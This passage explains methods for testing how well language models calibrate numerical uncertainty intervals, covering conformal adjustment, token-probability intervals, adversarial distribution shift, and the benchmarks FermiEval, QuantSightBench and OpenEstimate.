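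The paper also offers a possible cause. A model that reasons in writing commits to one line of reasoning, and its final answer reflects only the uncertainty left within that line. For the pennies, it might settle on one figure for the area of Pennsylvania and not account for the chance that the figure is wrong. Epstein and colleagues measure the effect by how much the reasoning reduces the spread of the model's answers. However, good reasoning should also reduce the spread, so a reduction alone doesn't establish overconfidence.

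Hobor and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning is not the main cause of overconfidence. They ran their reasoning models at low, medium and high effort and found no significant difference in coverage overall. Two models that did no extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the others.

### Conformal adjustment with fifty past cases

Conformal adjustment doesn't require a theory of why the intervals are too narrow. The tester measures how far past intervals missed and uses those misses to adjust new ones. Romano, Patterson and Candès developed this method for statistical forecasts in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), and Epstein and colleagues use it. Suppose the tester has 50 past sellers with known minimums and wants 80% intervals.

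1. For each past seller, compute the miss distance, max(l − y, y − u), where l and u are the stated bounds and y is the true minimum. It is positive if the minimum lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For an interval of 76 to 84, a minimum of 61 has a miss distance of 15, and a minimum of 82 has a miss distance of −2.
2. Sort the 50 distances from smallest to largest and take the 41st. Call it q.
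3. For each new seller, subtract q from the lower bound and add q to the upper bound.

Suppose minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100. If the model always answers "76 to 84", q will be about 12, which widens the interval to about 64 to 96. If the model always answers "32 to 128", q will be about −32, which narrows the interval to about the same range.

The tester uses the 41st smallest past distance because it is the first to give at least 80% coverage. If nothing distinguishes the new seller from the 50 past ones, her miss distance is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. The chance that it is no larger than the 41st smallest past distance is therefore 41/51, or 80.4%. The 40th would give only 78.4%. In general, the tester finds the rank to use by multiplying the nominal level by one more than the number of past cases and rounding up.

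Romano and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least the nominal level. If no two distances are equal, average coverage also exceeds that level by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases, so here it is at most 82%. FermiEval's whole-number bounds produce many equal distances, so its adjusted intervals may cover somewhat more.

Widening an interval by the same amount on both sides doesn't correct its position. For the earlier interval "72 to 104", which is 8 dollars too high, q is about 4 and the new interval is 68 to 108. Coverage is now 80%, but all the missed values still fall below the interval. Romano and colleagues also give a version that adjusts each side separately. With 50 past cases, the tester takes the 46th smallest value of l − y for the lower bound and the 46th smallest value of y − u for the upper. Both bounds then move down by about 8 dollars, which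 gives 64 to 96 again.

### The luck of the past cases

The 80% guarantee is an average over all the sets of 50 past sellers the tester could have drawn. With any one set, q may be too small or too large, which makes every later interval too narrow or too wide. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that true coverage follows a Beta distribution. For 50 cases and an 80% level, this is Beta(41, 10), which has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. True coverage will be below 75% about 16% of the time and above 85% about 21% of the time.

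The formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a variance of about 0.16/(n + 2) for n past cases, so reducing the standard deviation to 2 percentage points takes about 400 cases.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that a user with few past cases needs a guarantee about the specific adjustment being used, because its coverage may be far from the average over imaginary repetitions. Choosing a higher rank is one way to get such a guarantee. With the 45th smallest distance instead of the 41st, the Beta formula gives a 95% chance that true coverage is at least 80%. This makes the intervals wider and raises average coverage to 88%.

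High nominal levels need far more past cases. At the 99.8% level, with all 500 training questions as past cases, the tester must take the 500th smallest distance, which is the worst miss. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past cases for 95% intervals, but with 15 cases the tester would need the 16th smallest distance, and there are only 15. The rule needs at least 19 cases at that level. At the 80% level it works with four, though the result would be very unreliable.

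### Better coverage and lower scores

In FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the nominal level for the main models. It also reduced the interval score in every case, by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The 54% reduction given in the paper's abstract matches only the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level. The table shows that model's results, including those for intervals from token probabilities.

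| Nominal level | Stated intervals: coverage, score | Token probabilities: coverage, score | Conformal adjustment: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63%, 27.92 | 85%, 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59%, 55.58 | 89%, 52.70 | 42.68 |
| 99% | 64%, 237.57 | 90%, 191.03 | 108.98 |

The repaired intervals are still poor. Their score of 20.78 at the 90% level is the same as that of intervals that always contain the answer but span almost 21 powers of ten. The adjustment corrects the model's confidence without adding any knowledge about the questions.

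FermiEval can use one adjustment, q, for all its questions because every answer is an exponent of 10. Adding 2 to an exponent multiplies the number by 100, whatever its size. For amounts in dollars, the tester can take logarithms first or make the adjustment proportional to the width of each stated interval.

Hobor and colleagues chose to widen intervals in proportion to their stated width. They divided each past error by the width of the stated interval, took a high quantile of these ratios, and extended new intervals by that many widths on each side of the point estimate. The multiplier was typically between 2 and 5. Extending by 2 widths on each side makes an interval 4 times as wide, so the intervals typically became 4 to 10 times as wide, not 2 to 5 times as Hobor and colleagues describe. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject.

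Proportional widening keeps any information in the model's widths, because an interval that was twice as wide as another remains twice as wide. However, it fails if the model gives a single point as its interval, as FermiEval's prompt sometimes allows, because a width of zero stays zero under any multiplier.

Neither version guarantees 80% coverage for each type of seller. The tester can adjust the intervals separately for each type, but if one seller in five is tight-lipped, 50 past cases include only about 10 tight-lipped sellers.

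### Intervals from token probabilities

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some providers let users see these probabilities. If the answer is a short whole number, the tester can treat the probabilities as the model's belief about the answer and build an interval from them, without asking the model for one.

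Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer with an integer only and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities of the integers to sum to 1, added integers in order of probability until their total probability passed the nominal level, and used the range from the smallest to the largest as the interval. As the table shows, coverage was much closer to the nominal level than with stated intervals. The score improved at 95% and 99% but got worse at 90%, and conformal adjustment did better at all three levels.

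One reason may be that the method can produce very wide ranges. Suppose the model assigns 60% to 13, 25% to 12, 8% to 3 and 7% to 14. The first two add up to 85%, so a 90% set must also include 3. The interval then runs from 3 to 13, although the model assigns almost no probability to anything from 4 to 11.

The comparison is also limited to one model, because the other two providers didn't reveal enough probabilities. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), seven of nine models returned no probabilities, and most of the values from the other two were above 0.99. That was a classification task, but an adversary with similar probabilities would give a single number as its 80% interval.

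Prices and costs are harder to read from the first token than exponents are. If a model writes 23 as "2" and then "3", the probability of "2" as the first token includes the probabilities of 2, 20, 23 and 200. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) handles two-digit numbers by multiplying the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second given the first. For analyses that need the full distribution, it also excludes cases where the visible valid answers have a total probability below 90%. Even a missing 10% could matter for an 80% interval, since all of it might lie beyond one bound.

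For longer numbers, the tester usually has to generate many answers and take their quantiles. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found a way that needs less computation for models whose internal workings are open. They trained small networks to predict the spread of a model's answers from its internal state before the model wrote anything. In their main experiments, on number series given to Llama-2-7B, the predictions closely matched the spread of 100 generated answers. Because these networks predict the model's answers, the tester still has to check the resulting intervals against the truth.

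It remains unclear whether token probabilities are generally better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that reached different conclusions, and it found that which method is better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers. Those comparisons concern the probability that an answer is right, so they don't settle the question for intervals.

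### When the other side changes its methods

Conformal adjustment assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of results. The assumption is reasonable for FermiEval, because its training and test questions come from the same collection. It is much less safe for an adversary, because the other side has a reason to change how it hides its number.

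Suppose sellers open 10 to 30 dollars above their minimum price, with every amount in that range equally likely. The buyer's model estimates the minimum by subtracting 20 dollars from the opening price, and it gives an interval of 4 dollars on either side. Its errors are spread evenly up to 10 dollars in either direction, so the interval contains the minimum 40% of the time. Conformal adjustment widens the interval to 8 dollars on either side, which raises coverage to 80%.

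Then the sellers learn to open 20 to 40 dollars above their minimums. The model's estimates are now 0 to 20 dollars too high, and the adjusted interval contains the minimum only 40% of the time. If the sellers open 30 to 50 dollars above, the interval never contains it. Checking the old cases would not reveal this problem, because the adjusted intervals are still perfectly calibrated on them.

A privacy attacker faces the same problem. In the cost study, an attacker can work out a firm's margin exactly from its disguised prompts when they use shared scaling. An attacker that adjusted its margin intervals on those prompts would shrink them to almost zero width. If the firm then switched to separate scaling, nearly all of the attacker's intervals would miss the true margin.

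To test whether an adjustment still works after such a change, a tester should hold back at least one method of hiding the number, compute q from the other methods, and report coverage on the held-out method separately. Mixing all the methods in both the calibration and test sets would make the cases exchangeable, but it would only measure how well the adjustment works against methods already in the adversary's past cases.

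### Outcomes that an opponent chooses

Exchangeability isn't always necessary if the adversary learns the true value after every case. Suppose the buyer's model widens its next interval by 4 dollars after a miss and narrows it by 1 dollar after a hit. If the width stays within fixed limits, the widening and narrowing must nearly cancel out over many sellers. This requires about four hits for every miss, so coverage approaches 80% however the sellers behave. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, works on a similar principle.

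An interval that reaches 80% coverage this way may still be useless. If a seller sees the interval and can choose any minimum from 0 to 1,000 dollars that falls outside it, the interval grows until it covers the whole range and can't miss. After a hit or two it shrinks enough to leave a small gap, the seller chooses a minimum in the gap, and the interval grows again. Coverage settles at 80%, but the buyer learns almost nothing from the interval.

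*Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret* (Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov, 2023) addresses this weakness. Its method takes an ordinary forecaster that gives a full probability distribution and corrects its probabilities after each outcome. If 30% of outcomes fall below the forecaster's 10% quantile, the method learns to treat that quantile as a 30% one.

The correction has two proven guarantees, which hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses. First, the corrected probabilities match the observed frequencies in the long run, to within a small tolerance. Second, the corrected forecasts do at most slightly worse than the original ones on a proper score for full distributions. The second guarantee rules out achieving calibration with useless ranges when the original forecasts were informative, but it offers little protection if they were poor.

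The corrected probabilities are partly random, because an opponent who can predict a forecast exactly can make it wrong. For example, a seller can spoil forecasts of whether her minimum is below 80 dollars by setting it above 80 whenever the forecast probability is at least 50%, and below 80 otherwise. The forecasts are then never calibrated. Drawing the forecast at random from nearby values prevents this, but only if she has to fix her minimum before she sees the draw.

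The theory also requires that outcomes lie within known bounds, which is easy to arrange for prices, and that the adversary learn the true value after every round, which real opponents rarely reveal. A buyer learns whether the seller accepted an offer but not the lowest price she would take, and a cloud provider may never see a customer's actual costs. A tester can reveal these numbers in an experiment, but the correction would stop updating once the adversary was in use.

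The guarantee also applies to averages over many rounds, so coverage can still differ between kinds of seller. The bound on the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. In tests on fish and water-flea toxicity, building energy use and Facebook comments, the method had the lowest calibration error of the four compared. None of those outcomes came from an opponent trying to defeat the forecasts, so only the proof supports the claim that the method protects against one.

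## Forecasts of small and very large quantities: QuantSightBench

FermiEval's questions have long-settled answers, so a model may have seen some of them in training. QuantSightBench, released in April 2026, is meant to prevent this by using numbers that appeared in the news only after the models' training data ended. Its models are ordinary forecasters, with nobody hiding the answers from them, but the benchmark is still useful for testing adversaries. Its answers range from fractions to amounts above 100,000, and a model with good intervals for small numbers may have poor ones for large numbers.

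### A thousand questions from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko used an automated pipeline to write questions from news articles, and kept 1,000 with numerical answers that came out between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and nearly a fifth concern politics. All 11 models have documented knowledge cutoffs before September 2025.

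Each model answered in three settings: with the question alone, with some background added, and with unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The nominal level was 90% except where the experiment varied it. The table shows coverage with news search for eight of the models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
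| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is under 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain even the smallest shortfall, though it could explain the gaps between adjacent models near the top of the ranking. The models fell short even though the prompt told them to give wide intervals if their searches found nothing relevant.

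Background information generally improved coverage. News search helped the weaker open-weight models most, including GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. It helped the strongest models less, and for two of them the published coverage is lower with search than with background alone. With background, GPT-5.1 had coverage of 76% to 78%, depending on how much reasoning it did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 70% to 73%. Search may have increased these models' confidence more than their accuracy, but the differences are small.

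Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort in the background setting. Claude Opus 4.5 gained most, rising from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained 2 to 3 points, and GPT-5.1 peaked at medium effort. Only Opus 4.5's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect of effort overall, so extra reasoning may help particular models without reducing overconfidence in general.

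### A score for numbers of any size

To put questions of every size on a common scale, Qin and Andriushchenko apply the interval score to logarithms. With natural logarithms, the score for one question is

score = ln(u/l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which ln y falls outside the range from ln l to ln u)

At the 90% level, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose a model's interval for a firm's unit cost is 50 to 100 dollars. If the true cost is inside the interval, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the true cost is 200 dollars, twice the upper bound, the miss adds 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. A true cost of 25 dollars, half the lower bound, adds the same amount. Multiplying every dollar figure by a million would not change the scores, because the formula, like the log ratio for single estimates, depends only on ratios.

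The score stays proper because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of numbers. If the cost has a 5% chance of being at most 50 dollars, its logarithm has a 5% chance of being at most ln 50. For any increasing transformation g,

P(Y ≤ q) = P(g(Y) ≤ g(q))

so g turns the 5% quantile of Y into the 5% quantile of g(Y), and likewise for the 95% quantile. The interval score for ln Y is best, on average, when the bounds are the 5% and 95% quantiles of ln Y. These are the logarithms of the same quantiles of Y, so a model still does best by stating its honest bounds. Averages don't carry over in this way. If a cost is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 dollars, its mean is 505, but the mean of its logarithms corresponds to 100.

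The honest interval is the same on the dollar and logarithmic scales, but the ranking of imperfect intervals can change. Suppose the true cost is 100 dollars, one model's interval is 40 to 90, and another's is 110 to 200. Both miss by 10 dollars. The first model scores better in dollars, with 250 against 290 (lower is better). The second scores better on the logarithmic scale, with 2.50 against 2.92, because its upper bound is less than twice its lower bound. The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing any results.

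The benchmark's average scores are poor. GPT-5.4 averages 7.32 with news search. If the score uses natural logarithms, a forecaster whose intervals always contained the truth would get 7.32 if each upper bound were about 1,500 times the lower bound.

A few very large errors could account for much of such an average. If a model answers "5" when the correct answer is 5,000, because it assumed the unit was thousands, the error adds about 138 points to its score for that question. Ten such answers in 1,000 would add 1.4 to the average. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 7.00, and a difference of two or three such answers would be enough to produce its lead over GPT-5.4. It would help to report how much of each average comes from the largest individual scores.

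### Zeros and negative numbers

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, yet zero is a natural lower bound for many quantities. If a model's interval for the deaths in an accident is 0 to 12 and 5 people die, the interval contains the true value but has infinite logarithmic width. The benchmark also has a question about the year's deficit in the silver market, which would be negative if supply exceeded demand. Qin and Andriushchenko don't explain how they score such cases.

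One remedy is to add a constant to every number before taking logarithms. This is also an increasing transformation, so the score remains proper, but the choice of constant matters a great deal. For example, the interval from 0 to 12 has a width of 2.6 if the constant is 1 and 7.1 if it is 0.01.

For quantities that can be negative, such as a firm's profit, the tester can use the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(x + √(x² + 1)). It is defined for every number, always increases, and behaves much like a logarithm for large amounts. It has a similar weakness, because switching from dollars to cents changes how much small amounts count. Either remedy is better than leaving out every answer with a lower bound of zero, which would remove some of the most cautious intervals from the test.

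### Asking for 80%, 90%, 95% or no level at all

Three models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also gave intervals at the 80% and 95% levels in the background setting. Their coverage was too low at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose. Unlike GPT-4o-mini in FermiEval, they widened their intervals when prompted for higher confidence, but not by enough. The paper shows these results only in a plot, with no exact figure for the 80% intervals.

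As with the bicycle seller, even a perfect forecaster's expected score gets worse as the level rises, so scores at different levels are not directly comparable. On the logarithmic scale, a true value twice the upper bound adds a penalty of 6.9 points at the 80% level, 13.9 at 90% and 27.7 at 95%.

It is therefore surprising that GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 scored better at the higher levels. If Qin and Andriushchenko used each level's own multiplier, the models' 95% intervals would have scored better as 80% intervals than the ones the models gave for that level. The 95% intervals already had the better score, and applying the smaller 80% multiplier can only improve it. A user who wanted 80% intervals from these models might have done better to ask for 95% intervals and treat them as 80% intervals. This would be a crude fix, and conformal adjustment on past cases would be safer.

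Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted interval score that combines several levels in one result. It multiplies each interval score by α/2, which is 0.1 at the 80% level and 0.025 at the 95% level, so each unit of a miss adds one point at every level. It then averages the weighted scores together with the error of the median forecast. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, uses 11 intervals and calls this score the de facto standard in epidemiology. The score fairly compares models that have all answered at the same levels.

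In another experiment, the prompt left the confidence level out.

| Model | 90% named: coverage, score | No level named: coverage, score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3%, 7.32 | 68.2%, 11.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6%, 7.00 | 67.0%, 10.71 |

Asking for a 90% interval raised coverage by about 7 points for both models. However, the 68.2% coverage without a stated level isn't by itself evidence of overconfidence, because those intervals had no target coverage. The score also treats these answers unfairly, since it applies the 90% penalty to models that weren't told to aim for 90%. The experiment does show that models give narrower ranges by default than when asked for 90%.

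Language models often add ranges to their forecasts without being asked. In Qin and Andriushchenko's example, GPT-5.1 forecast the population of greater Montreal in 2027 and added a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can check whether that range is calibrated, because it has no stated probability and could be a 50% interval or a 95% one. A tester who asks a negotiating model only for "a likely range" for the seller's minimum price will have the same problem.

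### Coverage for small and large answers

On QuantSightBench, the models' intervals contained the true value much more often for small quantities than for large ones. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%.

Overall coverage can hide a difference like this. Suppose an adversary states 80% intervals for the minimum prices of 100 bicycle sellers and 100 house sellers. Its intervals contain the true minimum for 95 of the bicycle sellers and 65 of the house sellers, so overall coverage is 160 out of 200, exactly 80%. But the intervals are too wide for bicycles and too narrow for houses, by more than chance would explain in either group. If 150 of the next 200 sellers are selling houses, overall coverage will fall to 72.5% even though the adversary hasn't changed. A single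 conformal adjustment learned from the first 200 cases would barely change the intervals, because overall coverage in those cases was already correct.

Part of the advantage for small answers may come from rounding. Many quantities between 1 and 10 are whole numbers, such as goals or seats, and an interval of 2 to 4 contains three of the ten possible values. A calibrated model's interval often has to cover slightly more than 90% of its probability because it can't include a fraction of a goal.

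Grouping questions by their true values can also make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. In the bicycle example, sellers' minimums are spread evenly from 60 to 100 dollars, so the calibrated 80% interval is 64 to 96. Its coverage is only 60% among sellers with minimums above 90, but 100% among those with minimums between 70 and 90. This happens because all the misses are at the extremes, so any group of extreme outcomes has a higher miss rate than the full set.

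The same difficulty arises with storms. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026), the 90% intervals for wind speed covered 91.7% of outcomes overall, but coverage fell below 90% for every method compared when storms went on to intensify rapidly. Forecasters can't identify those storms in advance, so the low coverage doesn't by itself mean they should have given wider intervals.

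In QuantSightBench this effect is probably modest for most questions. A group such as 1 to 10 spans a factor of ten, so a true value just above the model's upper bound will usually be in the same group as the model's forecast. The effect could be larger in the group above 100,000, which includes any question where the model forecast a few thousand and the answer was a million. Grouping the questions by the model's median forecast would avoid the problem, and the benchmark's search prompt already includes a request for that forecast.

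*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) groups populations by their fertility rate at the time of the forecast. On average across populations, the 80% intervals of the three statistical models it compares have coverage close to 80%. But for populations starting between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, one model's coverage falls to about 63% for forecasts 11 to 15 years ahead. Both the starting rate and the horizon are known when the forecast is made, so this fault could have been corrected.

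An adversary's tester can likewise group cases by the type of good, the opening price or the method of disguise.

### Whether intervals widen when errors grow

A good forecaster gives wider intervals for harder questions. To test whether models do this, Qin and Andriushchenko compare each interval's relative width with its relative error. These are the interval's width and the distance from its midpoint to the true value, each divided by the true value. For all the models, relative width tends to increase with relative error. Qin and Andriushchenko interpret this as a sign that the models adjust their intervals to the difficulty of the question.

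However, dividing both quantities by the same true value can produce this trend even when a model makes no adjustment, for example when it answers "50 to 150" to every question.

| True value | Width / true value | Error / true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

Width and error rise together even though the model gives the same interval every time. Using the midpoint can also exaggerate the error when an interval spans several orders of magnitude. The midpoint of 10 to 1,000 is 505, so if the model's median and the true value are both 100, the test records a 405% error for a perfect estimate.

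Logarithms avoid both problems. The tester can compare the interval's log width, ln(u/l), which doesn't depend on the outcome, with the absolute log ratio of the median to the true value. The model that always answers "50 to 150" then has the same width for every question, and no trend appears.

An adversary's intervals may widen as the estimates get harder, but not by enough. Suppose its estimates for talkative sellers are off by up to 10 dollars in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and its intervals extend 8 dollars each way. Coverage is 80%. For tight-lipped sellers, the errors run up to 40 dollars and the intervals extend 16 dollars each way, so coverage is only 40% even though the intervals are twice as wide. A more useful check is to sort the intervals by width and calculate coverage separately for the narrow and wide ones. If width follows difficulty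 closely enough, both groups will have about the same coverage.

The benchmark's news searches provide some evidence of this kind. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think models search more on harder questions, which seems likely. The number of searches is known before the outcome, so a model could have widened its interval when it had searched more. The fall in coverage means the intervals didn't widen enough, although part of the fall could come from less accurate models searching more often.

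Widening intervals can also raise coverage only slightly. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of forecasts for machine-learning experiments, the width of one set of intervals grew from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, while coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. This can happen if most of the extra width goes to questions where the narrower interval already contained the true value, or if the missed values are too far away for the wider interval to include them.

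### Questions about events that had already happened

Qin and Andriushchenko tried to keep only questions about uncertain future outcomes and remove those a model could answer by recalling a fact. Two of the three example questions in the paper don't meet that standard. One is how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. The answer is 300 billion dollars, which governments agreed to in November 2024. The other is how many deaths were confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171. The answer is 260.

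The benchmark's safeguards would not catch such questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through a model's training data from leaks through the information supplied with the question. QuantSightBench limits the first with its rule on knowledge cutoffs and the second with its cutoff for news articles. But a pledge from 2024 can appear in both the training data and the articles without breaking either rule, so a model can still look up the answer.

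Questions like these usually raise coverage, because a model that knows the answer can give a very narrow interval and still be right. If a tenth of the questions were of this kind and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, its coverage on the real forecasts would be 76.8% instead of 79.1%. If a fifth were, it would be 73.9%. Such questions also improve the interval score, since narrow correct intervals score close to zero.

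They can have the opposite effect if the known figure changes or is ambiguous. A model that finds an early death toll may give a narrow interval around it and miss the later confirmed one. A model that answers the climate question with 300,000,000,000 will miss if the answer key has 300, and receive an enormous penalty on the logarithmic scale. Three examples are too few to estimate how many questions have this fault. A tester could find out by checking when each event took place, and by looking for questions that several models, shown only the question, answer correctly with very narrow intervals.

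The equivalent mistake in testing an adversary would be to leave the hidden quantity somewhere in the conversation. If a seller mentions her minimum price, a narrow interval around it is evidence that the model read the message, but not much evidence of how well the model judges uncertainty.

### Results for newer models

QuantSightBench can't give a fair result for many newer models, because they may have learned the answers in training. Its questions cover September 2025 to January 2026, but GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff is December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's is April 2026. The review *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* warns that tests on questions with known outcomes are prone to error and often leak information, and it recommends live tournaments instead. New questions could also be written for each generation of models.

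*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) took the second approach with 80% intervals. The models read the plans of economic experiments and forecast results that were not yet in their training data, such as how much a programme would raise sales. Again, there was no adversary. Vivalt asked the models for the 10th and 90th percentiles and told them to allow for both sampling error in the reported result and uncertainty about the real effect.

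Coverage was between 74.7% and 82.9% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and for each of them Vivalt could not reject the hypothesis that it was 80%. GPT-5.1's coverage was only 65.3%. That model fell about 15 points short of its target both in this test and in QuantSightBench, which suggests that the newer models did better because they had improved, not because the questions were easier to judge. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.1 ran with lower limits on reasoning and output.

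The study's 1,459 questions come from 36 papers, and GPT-6 Astra's 862 come from 21, so there are fewer independent cases than questions. If the intervals for each paper's questions all hit or all missed, the standard error with 21 papers would be almost 9 percentage points. The true correlation is probably lower, but these results are still compatible with moderate miscalibration.

Vivalt also sorted the questions into five groups by interval width and found that errors were generally larger where the intervals were wider. It measured both in standard deviations of the outcome, so this test avoids dividing by the result the model is predicting. It is better evidence than QuantSightBench's that models give wider intervals on harder questions.

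The improvement doesn't extend to every task. *CausalDS* (2026) has models estimate the effect of one variable on another from data where the true effect is known. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. Across the twelve models tested, coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% with the worst measurements.

In 72% of the misses in *CausalDS*, the model's estimate and the middle of its interval were both within 25% of the true effect, so the interval was centred well but too narrow. In another 27%, the estimate was off by more than 25%. Wider intervals would correct most misses of the first kind with little loss of precision. For the second kind, an interval wide enough to include the true effect might be too wide to use, and the model would need a better estimate.

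## Estimates measured against a handful of real samples: OpenEstimate

A test of uncertainty needs answers that the tester knows and the model hasn't memorised. News questions like QuantSightBench's stop meeting this condition as newer models come out. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) instead computes new answers from existing data. It asks models to estimate averages for unusual groups of people, jobs and companies, then compares each model's error with the error of an estimate from five real samples. None of the models acts as an adversary, but a tester of adversaries could use the same method of making questions and the same five-sample comparison.

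### Averages that nobody has published

The data come from Glassdoor job listings, PitchBook's records of company funding and NHANES, a large American health survey. For most questions, a program picks one to three conditions at random, keeps the records that meet them and takes the average. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. The answer can be calculated from the survey's raw data, but probably no article states it. A model can still estimate it from what it knows about weight and diabetes.

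OpenEstimate has 178 questions: 43 on salaries, 61 on funding and 74 on health. Nineteen of them have no conditions and ask for an overall average, which a model may well have seen.

The program keeps a subgroup only if its average differs from the overall average by at least 5% and by more than one standard error. This stops a model from doing well by repeating the overall average, but it can also let in differences that are due to chance. Suppose adults weigh 80 kg on average, and so do the members of a small subgroup, but the survey contains so few of them that the standard error is 5 kg. The subgroup's average in the data will be below 75 kg or above 85 kg about 32% of the time, and the program will use it as a question only in those cases. A model that gives the correct 80 kg will then be marked as wrong by at least 5 kg, and its intervals may look too narrow.

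Random conditions prevent a model from recalling the answers, but one that can download files and run code could still calculate them exactly, because the health survey and the job listings are public. Ordinary web search seems to be less of a threat. Hobor and colleagues built similar questions, partly from the same data, and let some models search the web in a small preliminary test. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro.

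### Reading an 80% interval off a distribution

OpenEstimate asks models for a whole probability distribution instead of an interval. The model chooses one of three families of distributions and gives two numbers that set its centre and spread. The normal distribution is symmetric, the beta suits proportions between 0 and 1, and the lognormal suits positive amounts with a long upper tail, such as company valuations.

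The tester can then calculate the 10% and 90% quantiles. The table lists them for three example distributions from the benchmark's prompts.

| Stated distribution | Mean | Central 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 10 | 100 | 87.2 to 112.8 |
| Beta with parameters 5 and 15 | 25% | 13.4% to 37.8% |
| Lognormal, mean 250, standard deviation 150 | 250 | 105 to 436 |

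For a normal distribution, the interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the mean. The beta distribution has no such simple rule, but SciPy and most other statistical software can calculate its quantiles. For the lognormal, the tester first converts the two stated numbers to the logarithmic scale:

σ² = ln(1 + (150/250)²) = 0.307, so σ = 0.555

median = 250 / √(1 + (150/250)²) = 214

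Dividing the median by e^(1.28 × 0.555), which is 2.04, gives the lower bound, and multiplying by it gives the upper bound. A tester who treated this distribution as normal would get 58 to 442, and the lower bound would be much too low.

A single stated distribution gives an interval at every level, and its 95% interval is always wider than its 80% one. This prevents what happened with GPT-4o-mini in FermiEval, which gave much the same range whichever level the prompt named. The intervals can still be badly calibrated, and the three distribution families can't express every belief. For example, a buyer's model can't use any of them to put high probability on both about 60 and about 100 dollars as the price a seller will accept, and little on the prices in between.

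The stated spread must also refer to the right quantity. Adults' weights may have a standard deviation of 20 kg, but a well-informed model could estimate their average to within 2 kg. A model that gave 20 kg as its uncertainty about the average would produce an 80% interval 51 kg wide. The benchmark's main prompt therefore includes repeated warnings against confusing the two. For an adversary that has no information about a particular seller, the spread between sellers is the right uncertainty, because the hidden quantity is one seller's minimum, not the average of all sellers' minimums.

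### Worth five samples

To compare errors in kilograms with errors in dollars, Renda and colleagues divide the model's error by that of a statistical baseline:

error ratio = model's average absolute error / baseline's average absolute error

The baseline draws five records at random from the subgroup and estimates the subgroup's average from them. Its error is averaged over many such draws. If weights in a subgroup have a standard deviation of 20 kg, an estimate from five people is typically off by about 7.1 kg. A model that is off by 5 kg then has an error ratio of 5/7.1, or 0.70. If the baseline uses 30 people instead, it is typically off by 2.9 kg, and the same model's ratio is 1.7. The ratios are the same in pounds, and unlike percentage error, they remain usable when the true value is near zero.

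The published formula averages the errors over the questions in a domain before dividing, so it doesn't put different questions on a common scale. In the health data, an error of 10 units of cholesterol counts a hundred times as much as an error of 0.1 in a disease rate. Calculating a ratio for each question and averaging the ratios would fix this. Dividing by the baseline's error on each question is safe here because that error is an average over many draws, so it won't be close to zero by luck.

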